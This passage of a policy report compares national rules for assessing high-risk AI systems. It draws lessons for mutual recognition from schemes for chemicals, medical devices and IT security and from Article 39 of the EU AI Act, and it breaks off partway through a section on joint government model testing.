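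None of the five places requires an independent body to test the ranking software before sale, so a vendor could sell it in all of them without an outside report. For this product, the shortage of independent evidence is a bigger problem than any refusal to recognise such evidence.

### Which differences prevent recognition

One way countries' tiers differ is in the trigger, the rule that decides whether a system is in a tier at all. In the EU, the recruiter's role does not affect the software's classification. Colorado covers the software as long as its ranking influences the outcome. In Korea, under the ministry's guideline, the recruiter's review can take the software out of the tier.

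California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are closer to Korea's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. They also exempt many small companies, whereas Colorado's law covers organisations of any size. A vendor could therefore have duties in Colorado but not in California, even if employers in both states use the same tool in the same way.

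Different triggers complicate recognition but do not prevent it. A Korean vendor may have no assessment to send to the EU because Korean law never required one. It can still commission a test against the EU's requirements, and the EU loses nothing by reading the report, even if Korea considers the system low-impact. The two sides only need to avoid treating each other's classification as evidence, since whether Korea places a tool outside its high-impact tier may depend more on the recruiter than on the software.

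A more serious mismatch arises when similar labels cover different requirements. "High-impact" in Korea sounds like "high-risk" in the EU, and both laws require risk management, documentation and human oversight. But a Korean provider could produce a good file on how it protects employers without measuring whether its software marks down women, which is one of the EU's main questions about the software. The EU therefore could not accept that file as proof of compliance. Likewise, a Chinese test of whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable would not show that it ranks applicants fairly.

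This mismatch prevents countries from recognizing each other's certificates and decisions, at least for the requirements that differ, but they can sometimes still use each other's test data. If the Korean vendor had compared scores for men and women, an assessor in the EU could use that comparison and ask for whatever was missing. Governments can also reduce the mismatch. Korea, for instance, has promised to adapt its guideline on impact assessments to the EU's template for assessing effects on fundamental rights once that template exists.

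Korean law treats a company as having met its duties for high-impact AI if it has taken equivalent measures under the conditions in the decree. The decree applies this to products such as digital medical devices and self-driving cars, if they comply with the Korean laws for their sector. Park does not mention any foreign law that qualifies, but adding one might be easier than negotiating a new treaty.

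The remaining mismatch is in who assesses the system, which may be the provider, a private body or a state agency. This matters very little for ranking software, because the EU accepts the provider's own assessment, and a provider in Seoul can carry one out just as a provider in Munich can. For remote biometric identification, however, the EU may require assessment by a notified body. When it does, a Korean provider's self-assessment cannot be recognised as a substitute, however thorough it is.

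Mutual recognition is easier between two countries that both use private testing bodies, because they can use accreditation to agree on which bodies are competent. Vietnam and the EU might manage this for some products, if Vietnam's recognised bodies can test against EU requirements. A state agency's approval is harder to transfer. When the Chinese authorities accept a filing, they are judging what content a service may show the Chinese public. Another government has no reason to adopt that judgement, and China is unlikely to let a foreign laboratory make it.

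### Whether the variety is worth its cost

The case for different national rules begins with the different kinds of harm AI does. Park argues that harms from AI often resemble the older harms in each field, so a single set of duties for hospitals, banks and employers tends to duplicate existing laws. Countries also disagree about what to protect, such as whether to accept a few more unfair rejections to avoid burdening small software companies. A treaty that forced them to agree would probably produce vague rules or none.

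Variety also lets countries learn from each other. Kulothungan and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Adaptive AI Governance*, want to combine the strengths of American, European and Asian approaches in one framework. Korea has already borrowed from the EU, and it took the term "high-impact" from a Canadian bill that never became law.

However, this kind of learning works only if somebody applies the rules and records what happens. Colorado repealed its first law before it took effect, so nobody found out whether its impact assessments would have reduced discrimination. Korea's grace period helps companies but delays evidence about enforcement. In the meantime, queries to Korea's help desk at least show which parts of the law companies do not understand. Each January from 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report how many cases the office has brought and how often companies got time to correct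 a violation, but this duty expires in 2030.

The argument against varied rules is that they cost companies money. Kulothungan and Gupta themselves warn that divergent rules obstruct cooperation and common standards. Crenshaw complains that Colorado's draft rules depart unnecessarily from similar state and federal ones, and that the attorney general has published no estimate of the cost. The Chamber represents the businesses that would pay, but the complaint is plausible. A vendor that sells in all five places in the table needs several sets of documents about the same software. Large companies can spread that cost over many customers, while a start-up may stay out of some markets.

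Some of this duplication comes from differences in method rather than values. Two countries may reasonably disagree about how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable, but they gain little from measuring the gap in incompatible ways. Some differences in testing are still necessary. The ethnic categories in an American bias test may be of little use in Korea, and a tool that works well on English CVs may do badly on Korean ones.

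Common methods have some support beyond Western governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report by a programme of the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". It also assesses how prepared 24 countries were to govern the most capable AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively strong in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. For a country that cannot yet test a model, a reliable foreign report would provide new information rather than duplicate its own work.

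## How mutual recognition works for chemicals, medical devices and IT security

Governments already rely on foreign assessments of pesticides, medical devices, firewalls and many other products. Some of these arrangements have worked for decades, while others never began operating. Their success depends largely on how much the importing country has to accept.

### What trade law requires

Article 6 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires countries to accept foreign results but leaves them wide room to refuse. An importing country may first ask for talks about the competence of the foreign assessors, and it may limit acceptance to assessors that the exporting government has designated.

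Two further clauses encourage but do not require members to be willing to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, and to let foreign assessors take part in their assessment procedures on the same terms as domestic assessors. Still, a country that refused every foreign result without looking at it would probably breach Article 6.

If a product changes after its assessment, Article 5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets the authority check only what it needs to be confident that the product still complies. This rule is easy to apply to a kettle with a new plug, but after an update to an AI model, people may not know which of its abilities have changed, so it is hard to say which tests the authority can skip. The agreement also covers only products, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, which falls under separate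 WTO rules.

In March 2024 the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade adopted guidelines to help regulators choose assessment procedures. ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment* notes that the guidelines mention accreditation as a source of confidence in assessors. Companies seem to like being assessed at home mainly because it is faster. In a survey of Taiwanese firms, presented in the WTO's *Thematic sessions on conformity assessment procedures* (2016), saving time came first, ahead of easier communication with the laboratory and lower costs.

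### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran the worldwide arrangement among accreditation bodies for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the one for certification bodies. They merged on 1 January 2026, and the new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), announced its own recognition arrangement the same day. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, reports in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026) that this arrangement replaces the two older ones and that the organisation has members and stakeholders from 142 countries. Many laws and guidelines still use the old names.

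Suppose a laboratory in Brazil tests a kettle for sale in Britain. Brazil's accreditation body assesses the laboratory and confirms that it can do this test. Evaluators from other countries' accreditation bodies check the Brazilian body through a regional group, the Inter American Accreditation Cooperation (IAAC). According to IAAC's *International recognition*, the group must pass an evaluation every four years to keep its worldwide recognition. There are six such groups, including European Accreditation.

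The arrangement binds accreditation bodies, not governments, so a British regulator can still reject the laboratory's report unless a law or treaty requires the regulator to accept it. The evaluators mainly check whether the body below them follows the relevant standard, so a laboratory that follows a poor test method perfectly can keep its accreditation. This would matter a great deal for AI, though it matters little for kettles, whose test methods are old and well understood.

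### Chemicals: countries accept the data

The most successful scheme is also the one that requires countries to accept the least from each other. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run this system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, since 1981. A binding OECD decision requires member countries to accept each other's safety data on chemicals "for purposes of assessment" if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines, which describe how to run each test, and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover how a laboratory plans, records and archives its work.

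The second condition is meant to prevent fraud, which a good test method doesn't rule out. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing firms, had faked many of its safety studies.

Each country has a monitoring programme that periodically inspects its laboratories. Inspectors from other countries evaluate each programme on site every ten years, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. A government with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask that laboratory's home country about it, and a company can tell the OECD if a country rejects its data. Seven countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, take part on the same terms. No country has to accept data from a country whose programme has not passed the OECD's evaluation, according to the OECD's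 *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*.

Mutual acceptance spares a company from repeating a study, but each government can still draw its own conclusions from the data and decide how much contamination to tolerate. The EU, for example, withdrew its approval of the weedkiller atrazine over groundwater contamination, while American farmers still use it.

The savings are large. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, published in 2019, estimated them at about €309.5 million a year after costs. Pesticides account for almost two-thirds of the gross figure, and the calculation for them is simple:

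- Companies launch about 11 new pesticides a year and spend €21.5 million on testing each one, or €236.5 million in total.
- They sell each pesticide in 3.5 world regions on average, so 2.5 regions receive data from elsewhere.
- Without the common rules, each of those regions would reject an estimated 35% of the data, and companies would have to repeat the tests.
- The saving is therefore 2.5 × 35% × €236.5 million, or about €206.9 million.

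The 35% is the weakest number because it comes from a survey that asked companies, which benefit from the system, about a situation they have not experienced. The OECD considers it conservative. The conclusion hardly depends on it, because even if regions rejected only 2% of the data, the saving on pesticides would be about €11.8 million, more than the €8.4 million a year that the whole programme costs. That cost covers OECD staff and the delegates' time and travel but not the national laboratory inspections, which probably makes the estimated net saving somewhat too high. The estimate also leaves out what companies gain by selling their products sooner, which would raise it.

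The OECD estimated that its programme also avoids the use of about 32,700 animals a year in testing new industrial chemicals alone. It attributed roughly 22,800 of these to shared data and the rest to methods that predict a chemical's effects without a new experiment.

The main weakness is that the test methods need constant work. The OECD depends on governments and others to contribute experts and extra money, and it worries that agreement will take longer as the science gets harder and more countries join. So far it has kept updating the methods. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) describes the latest revisions, which include a new animal-free method for measuring whether a substance raises the activity of certain enzymes.

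### Medical devices: one audit, five decisions

The Medical Device Single Audit Program covers a manufacturer's quality management, meaning how it designs, makes and monitors its devices. It does not test the devices. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States take part. A manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the programme has recognised, and all five regulators can use the resulting report.

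The audit follows ISO 13485, the international standard on quality management for medical devices, plus each country's own extra rules. DNV's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, from a company that sells these audits, lists those rules and notes that the American rules have incorporated ISO 13485 since February 2026. The audit covers the differences between the countries' laws, so the countries did not have to harmonise them first, but the instructions for auditors now run to 215 pages.

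Slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explain that each country defines how it uses the outcome. The article *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices* shows how far these uses differ:

| Country | What the regulator does with the audit |
| --- | --- |
| Canada | Requires it for all devices except those in the lowest risk class |
| Brazil | Uses it to issue certificates of good manufacturing practice |
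| Japan | Uses it to reduce its own work, and may replace a site visit with a remote audit |
| Australia | Uses it to avoid duplicate audits when it recognises approvals from abroad |
| United States | Accepts the report, but not in place of inspections for a suspected problem, a follow-up or an approval |

The regulators assess the auditing organisations and decide which ones to recognise, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to find a lenient auditor. A company that sells in all five countries can have one routine audit instead of the several it might otherwise have had. In a question-and-answer document, the FDA (2022) describes the aim as sharing work while "respecting the sovereignty of each authority".

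Keeping that sovereignty limits what the audit can decide. A well-run company can still design a bad pacemaker, so regulators have to review the device separately. McCarty (2025) reports in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits* that the FDA cannot use the audits at all for its decisions before a device goes on sale.

Still, the modest scope seems to make the programme easy to join. At the programme's forum in June 2026, the United Kingdom and South Korea expressed interest in joining its governing council, according to *Call to manufacturers* (2026) by MedTech Europe, the industry's European association. Several regulators were also exploring whether to combine the shared audit with an audit under their own rules. The EU is only an observer, and MedTech Europe was looking for manufacturers willing to let European regulators watch a combined audit. By watching, a regulator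 can learn a good deal about foreign auditors before it has to rely on them.

### IT security: a smaller promise after 2014

Software is the closest of these products to AI. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product against stated security requirements, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise that certificate.

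Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Cyprus joined the second group in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A small country can therefore benefit from certification without building its own laboratories.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from basic testing at level 1 to mathematical verification of the design at level 7. The guide *Common Criteria Evaluation* explains that the levels show how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is.

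The original arrangement of 2000 covered certificates up to level 4. Members ratified a narrower replacement in September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI, Germany's IT security agency, members now recognise ordinary evaluations only up to level 2, along with an assessment of how the vendor fixes security flaws. They also recognise evaluations against a "collaborative protection profile", a shared set of security requirements for one type of product.

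One reason for the change was that a thorough evaluation could take so long that the vendor had released a newer version by the time the certificate arrived. The other was that results were hard to compare between laboratories. At the higher levels, an evaluator spends more time judging the design and the source code, and a second laboratory may reasonably reach a different judgement. A profile replaces some of that judgement with specific tests that any competent laboratory should be able to repeat.

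Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* explains that vendors, laboratories, governments and academics write the profiles together. A committee of the member countries must review a profile before evaluations against it count for recognition. The groups writing the profiles also keep revising the tests, and in late 2025, for example, they asked for public comments on changes to the disk encryption tests.

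The members therefore gave up depth to get comparable results. This was probably the right choice for an arrangement with so many members, but a government buying equipment for its secret services learns less from a foreign certificate than it might want. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise each other's certificates up to level 4, and higher ones for products such as smart cards, where their laboratories had long worked closely together. Members of a small group can get to know each other's laboratories well enough to trust their judgement, which is much harder across thirty countries.

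A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, so a vendor that fixes a security hole will then be selling a version the laboratory hasn't tested. Critics quoted in the encyclopedia article *IEC 15408* also complained that the arrangement has no permanent staff to monitor compliance. Members assess each other's certification bodies, so the system depends on officials being willing to criticise their colleagues abroad.

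### The EU-US agreement of 1998

In 1998 the EU and the United States tried to cover six sectors in one agreement. Each side kept its own rules, but the agreement was meant to let American bodies assess products against European requirements and European bodies assess them against American ones. Each sector had its own annex, and the results were very uneven.

| Annex | What happened |
| --- | --- |
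| Telecommunications equipment | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Worked |
| Recreational boats | Worked, mainly by letting American bodies certify boats for Europe |
| Electrical safety | Never worked properly |
| Medical devices | Never came into full operation |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Stalled, then worked after a new annex in 2017 |

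Mutual recognition was easiest under the annexes on telecommunications and interference. A laboratory measures a device's radio emissions against a numerical limit, and two good laboratories should get nearly the same figure. The Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator for this sector, was also starting to let private American bodies certify equipment, so accepting European ones was a fairly small further step.

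Electrical safety tests are well established, but the US and the EU disagreed about who could approve the laboratories that perform them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has its own procedure for recognising laboratories that test workplace equipment, and it insisted that European laboratories go through it. The EU had expected the US to accept laboratories designated by EU member states, but OSHA did not consider itself bound to carry out the commitment that trade negotiators had signed in that way.

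The FDA had similar doubts about medicines. The original annex gave it three years to determine whether European inspectorates were equivalent to its own, but it did not finish. In 2012 Congress gave it clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections, and the new annex of 2017 let it assess EU countries one at a time. The news item *MRA with FDA* reports that the approval of Lithuania and Ireland brought the number of approved countries to 14. By July 2019 the FDA had approved every member state for human medicines.

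This took more than twenty years from the first signature, but the second attempt took less than three years. The FDA could now start relying on the French inspectorate while it was still examining the Slovak one, instead of having to declare the whole European system equivalent at once. It also kept the right to inspect any factory itself.

The failures are probably more instructive for AI than the successes. The agreement gave the same legal form to measurements of radio waves and judgements about medical devices, and it relied on regulators developing the necessary trust afterwards. Some had little reason to develop it, because they would be blamed if a foreign assessor approved a dangerous device, while manufacturers would get the savings.

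### How Switzerland lost recognition

Switzerland had a much closer arrangement with the EU. Under an agreement in force since 2002, the two recognised each other's assessments in many sectors, including medical devices. Swiss law largely copied EU law, so Swiss and German assessors applied practically the same rules.

The EU's new Medical Devices Regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021. The two sides had to update the agreement, which still referred to the old law, but the EU refused to do so without progress on a broader treaty about Switzerland's access to its single market. The Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty the day the regulation began to apply.

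Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint a representative inside the EU and meet the same import requirements as companies from any other outside country. The EU also stopped accepting certificates from assessors based in Switzerland, although nobody had found a fault in a Swiss laboratory or device. Switzerland continued to accept EU certificates because its hospitals needed the products, so recognition became one-sided. In 2022 the Swiss parliament told the government to also allow devices approved under non-European systems, such as the American one.

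The EU had a serious objection to letting a country benefit from the single market without an agreed way to keep the rules aligned and settle disputes. But the disagreement harmed hospitals and manufacturers, even though it had nothing to do with the safety of the devices. In December 2024 the two sides finished negotiating a package of treaties that would restore recognition, subject to political approval.

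The agreement's weakness was that it had to be updated whenever the law changed, and each update gave either side a chance to demand something else. An agreement on AI would face this problem often, since the EU has already amended the AI Act and South Korean legislators want to amend their own law.

### What the working schemes have in common

The schemes that work share five conditions, although they meet them to different degrees:

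- They use a stable test method, which members revise together. For AI, developers and governments still change their safety tests every few months, and two laboratories can get different results from the same model.
- The product stays the same after testing, or someone checks it again. An AI system changes so often that an accurate audit finding may become misleading "within days or weeks", as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn.
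- Somebody inspects the assessors, and somebody else inspects the inspectors. For the most capable AI models, an accreditation programme for auditors was still only one of the Brundage and colleagues proposals in January 2026.
- The scope is narrow. "This version completed 12 of these 40 hacking tasks with these tools" is a result another country might accept, while "this model is safe" is not.
- Each country can refuse a result or make its own final decision. This should be the easiest condition for AI, because no government has to give up its power to keep a dangerous model off its market.

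The second condition looks like the hardest for AI to meet because a chatbot, unlike a chemical, may change overnight. The medical device programme suggests a way around this. Companies change too, so its auditors return every year. An AI test report could likewise name the exact version and the safeguards in place, and expire when either changes. That would work for a model with a few major releases a year, but it would be much less useful for a product whose developer adjusts it every week, unless the later checks were quick and mostly automatic.

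The test method may be the bigger obstacle in practice. Chemists could write the OECD's test guidelines because they broadly agreed on how to tell whether a substance harms a rat. Common Criteria started with more ambitious evaluations and then had to settle for ones that laboratories could repeat. AI evaluators could avoid some of that trouble by starting with a few narrow tests, even if these miss part of what governments want to know.

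Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee recognition, as Switzerland found. A country also needs a legal route for accepting the result. For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 39 of the AI Act provides that route. It allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU.

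## When the EU can accept an assessment made abroad

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its home country and the body either meets the requirements of Article 31 or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance" (European Commission, *Article 39*). The rule has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, and the Digital Omnibus did not change it. It seems to have had no practical effect yet, because none of the EU's recognition agreements appears to cover the AI Act.

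### What the two conditions mean

Article 31 lists the requirements for notified bodies in the EU, which must be independent of the provider and have suitable staff, procedures and cybersecurity. The first requirement in the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31 Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies* is that the body be established under the law of a member state, which no foreign laboratory can meet. A laboratory in Seoul would therefore have to rely on Article 39's provision for an equivalent level of compliance, and show that it is as competent and independent as a European body. Article 39 does not specify who decides whether a laboratory has shown this, so the agreement would have to.

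Article 39 also does not specify what the agreement must cover. Read very literally, it would allow an agreement on medicines to qualify. The European Commission's *Recital 127* page suggests a stricter reading, since it links the agreement to the recognition of AI assessment results. Under the recital, the Commission should also "actively explore" international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself, and this one sets no deadline and lists no countries.

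### Which agreements exist

In 2023 the European Commission listed seven partners with mutual recognition agreements: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. South Korea and the United Kingdom were not among them. The table matches the sectors that the OECD lists for five of the partners with Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly only to products in Section A of that annex.

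| Partner | Products in Section A | Products in Section B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | Toys, lifts, cableways, radio equipment, protective equipment, gas appliances, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, medical devices (chapter out of date) | Machinery, motor vehicles, tractors |
| Canada | Toys, recreational craft, radio equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | Machinery |
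| New Zealand | Medical devices, pressure equipment, telecommunications equipment | Machinery |
| Japan | Radio and telecommunications equipment | None |
| United States | Telecommunications equipment; the 1998 agreement also included recreational boats | Marine equipment |

Israel's entries cover only medicine factories and laboratory practice, so they have no overlap with Annex I.

A mutual recognition agreement covers only the laws it names, so one that covers lifts does not automatically cover the AI in them. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the EU's current agreement with Switzerland does not include the AI Act's requirements. A Swiss manufacturer would have to meet those requirements separately, even if a Swiss body had already assessed the product. It might then need a Swiss assessor for the lift and an EU assessor for its AI safety component.

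Machinery may be easier, because its AI requirements will be in the Machinery Regulation, where Article 39 does not apply. The EU's agreements with Switzerland, Canada and New Zealand already cover machinery. If the partners update the machinery chapters to include the new requirements, their assessors could check the AI in an industrial robot without an agreement on the AI Act.

### Same rules or only the same assessors

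The Swiss agreement shows two ways to design an AI chapter. In most of its 20 sectors, the two sides treat their rules as equivalent, so a manufacturer can sell a product in the EU after a Swiss body has assessed it under Swiss law. SECO's *MRA Switzerland*, from the Swiss economics ministry, lists two exceptions: hot-water boilers and prepackaged goods. Swiss exporters of these have to follow EU rules, but a Swiss body can still assess them.

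The EU's agreement with Australia follows the more modest design throughout. Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (EEAS), the EU accepts test reports and certificates from designated Australian bodies, but neither side accepts the other's standards or regards them as equivalent.

The arrangement for boilers, in which a Swiss laboratory assesses them against European rules, looks far more realistic for AI. Few countries have a law close enough to the AI Act for the EU to treat it as equivalent, but a Korean laboratory could learn to assess AI systems against Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

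### Whether an AI agreement is coming

Switzerland has the most obvious route. MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) reports that Switzerland and the EU signed a package on 2 March 2026 that would update their recognition agreement. The update covers the same number of sectors as before and does not include AI. But the protocol published by the Council of the EU lets a joint committee add chapters if either side proposes one and both agree. An AI chapter would therefore not need a new treaty, although the package has to take effect first.

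It would still be awkward, because the package commits Switzerland to keeping up with EU law in the areas it covers. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), Swiss law will have to achieve the result that the relevant EU law aims at, but need not copy its wording. The government had considered a Swiss law in line with the AI Act, and said in an overview that this could help exporters but would mean a high level of regulation. It chose a lighter approach, based on the Council of Europe's AI convention and changes to individual sectors' laws. *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, by the law firm CMS, mentions recognition of AI Act assessments only as a possible additional measure. Switzerland could ask for the boiler design, but the EU might well see that as access to its market without the matching obligations.

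Canada and Japan could try to extend their existing agreements, while South Korea and the United Kingdom would need new ones. It is unclear whether the Commission has opened talks on AI assessments with any of the four. Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, wants an EU-UK agreement on conformity assessment in general. It worries that if British and EU rules diverge, its members will have to use British assessors to sell in Britain. This is a good commercial reason for an agreement, but it applies to pressure equipment and drones at least as much as to AI.

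Reciprocity is likely to be a problem in any such talks. South Korea does not require an outside assessor for high-impact AI, so European laboratories would gain very little from being able to assess systems against Korean law. The EU does have another reason to want an agreement, since it may not have enough notified bodies when the duties for biometric systems begin in December 2027. However, negotiating an agreement and then checking the foreign assessors could easily continue past that date.

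### Products that an agreement would not help

Providers of most high-risk software would gain nothing from an agreement under Article 39. The provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system assesses it by internal control, so there is no third-party certificate to recognise. A company in Seoul can already do this assessment itself and can use a Korean laboratory's tests. The main extra duty for a company outside the EU is to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the documents available and deals with the authorities.

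An agreement could also cover manufacturers' own declarations, as the Swiss one does (EUR-Lex, 2017). The EU would then accept a hiring-software company's declaration that it complies with its home country's law. But that requires equivalent rules, and the EU has little reason to accept such a declaration if the home country's law does not require the company to test for bias.

Recognition of assessors matters in two areas: biometrics, and AI in products that need an outside assessment. Even in biometrics, a private laboratory abroad cannot act as the notified body for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, because a market surveillance authority has that role.

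Systems that the AI Office supervises are another uncertain case. They include biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus requires the Commission to delegate their assessment to notified bodies "designated in accordance with this Regulation". A foreign body authorised under Article 39 does the work of a notified body, but it is unclear whether it counts as a designated one. A future agreement would need to settle this, because the companies affected include the largest AI developers.

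### A laboratory in Seoul

Suppose a Korean company wants to sell software to market researchers in the EU. The software uses a webcam to read viewers' emotions while they watch test versions of advertisements. As with the emotion-reading art installation, a notified body must assess the software as long as the harmonised standards are incomplete. A laboratory in Seoul has already tested it on faces of different ages and ethnic groups.

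Under an agreement, the Korean authorities would probably designate the laboratory, and the EU could object. The designation could use the AI Act's codes, one for emotion recognition and one for systems that process images and video. The laboratory would then carry out the whole Annex VII procedure against EU requirements and issue a certificate valid in the EU.

Without an agreement, the laboratory cannot obtain this status by applying to Brussels or Berlin, because an assessor has to apply to the authority of the member state where it is established, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*. The software company must therefore go to a notified body in the EU, with the Seoul report as part of its evidence.

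| Step | With an agreement | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing the software | Seoul laboratory | Seoul laboratory; the EU body may repeat or add tests |
| Audit of the company's procedures | Seoul laboratory | EU notified body |
| Review of the technical documentation | Seoul laboratory | EU notified body |
| Certificate | Seoul laboratory | EU notified body |
| Later audits | Seoul laboratory | EU notified body |
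| Declaration of conformity and CE marking | Software company | Software company |
| Registration in the EU database | Software company | Software company |
| Representative in the EU | Required unless the agreement waives it | Required |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports | Software company | Software company |
| Power to order the software off the market | EU authorities | EU authorities |

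The agreement would save the company a second assessor's fees, and probably some travel, translation and waiting time. It would not relax any requirement: if the software works badly on older people's faces, the Seoul laboratory has to deal with that just as a European one would. The waiver in the table is realistic, since Swiss manufacturers in sectors with working recognition do not need a representative in the EU.

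The agreement would expose the EU to more risk, because nobody in the EU would have to read the Seoul report before the software went on sale. Without the agreement, a European assessor would read the report critically and could ask why the laboratory tested only 40 people over 70. The Swiss agreement also covers products from anywhere in the world, so under a similar one a Californian company could choose the Seoul laboratory because it had heard the laboratory was lenient. Under the Swiss protocol, the joint committee decides whether to withdraw recognition from a contested assessor. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, preferably one faster than a committee that acts by consensus.

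### Other routes for the Seoul laboratory

The simplest alternative is to set up a subsidiary in a member state. The subsidiary could apply to become a notified body like any other company there. It would need its own competent staff in the EU, which is affordable for a large testing group but perhaps not for a small specialist laboratory.

A European notified body could also subcontract the testing to the Seoul laboratory. Article 33 of the AI Act allows this for specific tasks if the provider agrees, and the notified body remains fully responsible for the work. It must also make sure that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, which include establishment in a member state. A strict authority might therefore object to a Korean subcontractor, although the requirement makes more sense for the body that signs the certificate than for a laboratory that runs tests. If authorities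 accept the arrangement, the company gets much of what an agreement would give it, since the Seoul laboratory does the testing and a European body checks the work and issues the certificate.

Shared international standards make that check easier. Jacobs and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 17025 is the accreditation standard for testing laboratories. If Korea's accreditation body has accredited the laboratory for emotion-recognition tests under this standard, the European assessor has some independent evidence that the laboratory is competent. But accreditation alone does not give the laboratory the legal power to issue an EU certificate.

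Once the European harmonised standards are complete, the software company can follow them and use internal control, which could remove the problem entirely. For biometrics, finishing the standards may therefore help foreign companies more than years of negotiation would, but it would also remove the compulsory outside check for everyone.

One-sided acceptance mostly consists of other countries accepting EU certificates. A country outside the EU can do this without an agreement, as Switzerland does for medical devices. The EU cannot do the same for foreign certificates, because Article 39 requires an agreement before a foreign body can act as a notified body. A European assessor can still treat a foreign report as evidence and decide how much of it to rely on.

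For countries close to the EU, the European Commission also lists full integration through the European Economic Area, which includes Norway and Iceland, and special agreements for those that align their product laws and testing systems with the EU's. These options are of little use to South Korea or Canada, which have no plans to adopt all of EU product law.

### Reports on general-purpose models

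Article 39 does not cover safety evaluations of general-purpose models, because notified bodies do not assess these models. A foreign institute's report can still reach the AI Office. Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model before release and finds that it can break into a simulated company network. The developer can include the institute's report in its Model Report if it has received a copy and is free to share it. If the developer leaves the report out, the Office can use its power to request documents, provided it knows the report exists. The Office can also read anything the institute publishes.

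This doesn't require a treaty, because the Office remains free to disagree with the institute. The Office might accept the network test, ask the developer for the logs, and use its own limited staff time on biological risks that the institute did not examine. The developer gets less certainty than it would from a certificate, since the Office can demand the same network test again. But the arrangement can start now, with a single test that both sides understand.

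## What governments found by testing the same models together

Before the AI Office relies on a British hacking test, it would help to know whether the Office would have got a similar result by running the test itself. Three exercises in which government institutes tested the same models together provide some evidence. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the lessons about method remain much more useful.

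### The International Network

The institutes ran the exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, each represented by a government institute or office that works on AI testing. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched the network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The members first met that November in San Francisco.

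Until December 2025 its name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. As the headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) points out, one word has gone. The UK became the coordinator at the same time, and the official statement described a "re-focus" on developing methods of testing and evaluation. The joint exercises had concentrated on methods from the start, so the new name arguably describes them better than the old one did. In July 2026 the Network also completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. (UK AISI is the British member, the AI Security Institute.)

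### November 2024: one model, three scores

For the pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. On two of them the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the three institutes' scores side by side:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
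| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths problems (GSM8K), correct answers | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines two things: how much of what the model answers is right, and how much of the right answer it finds.

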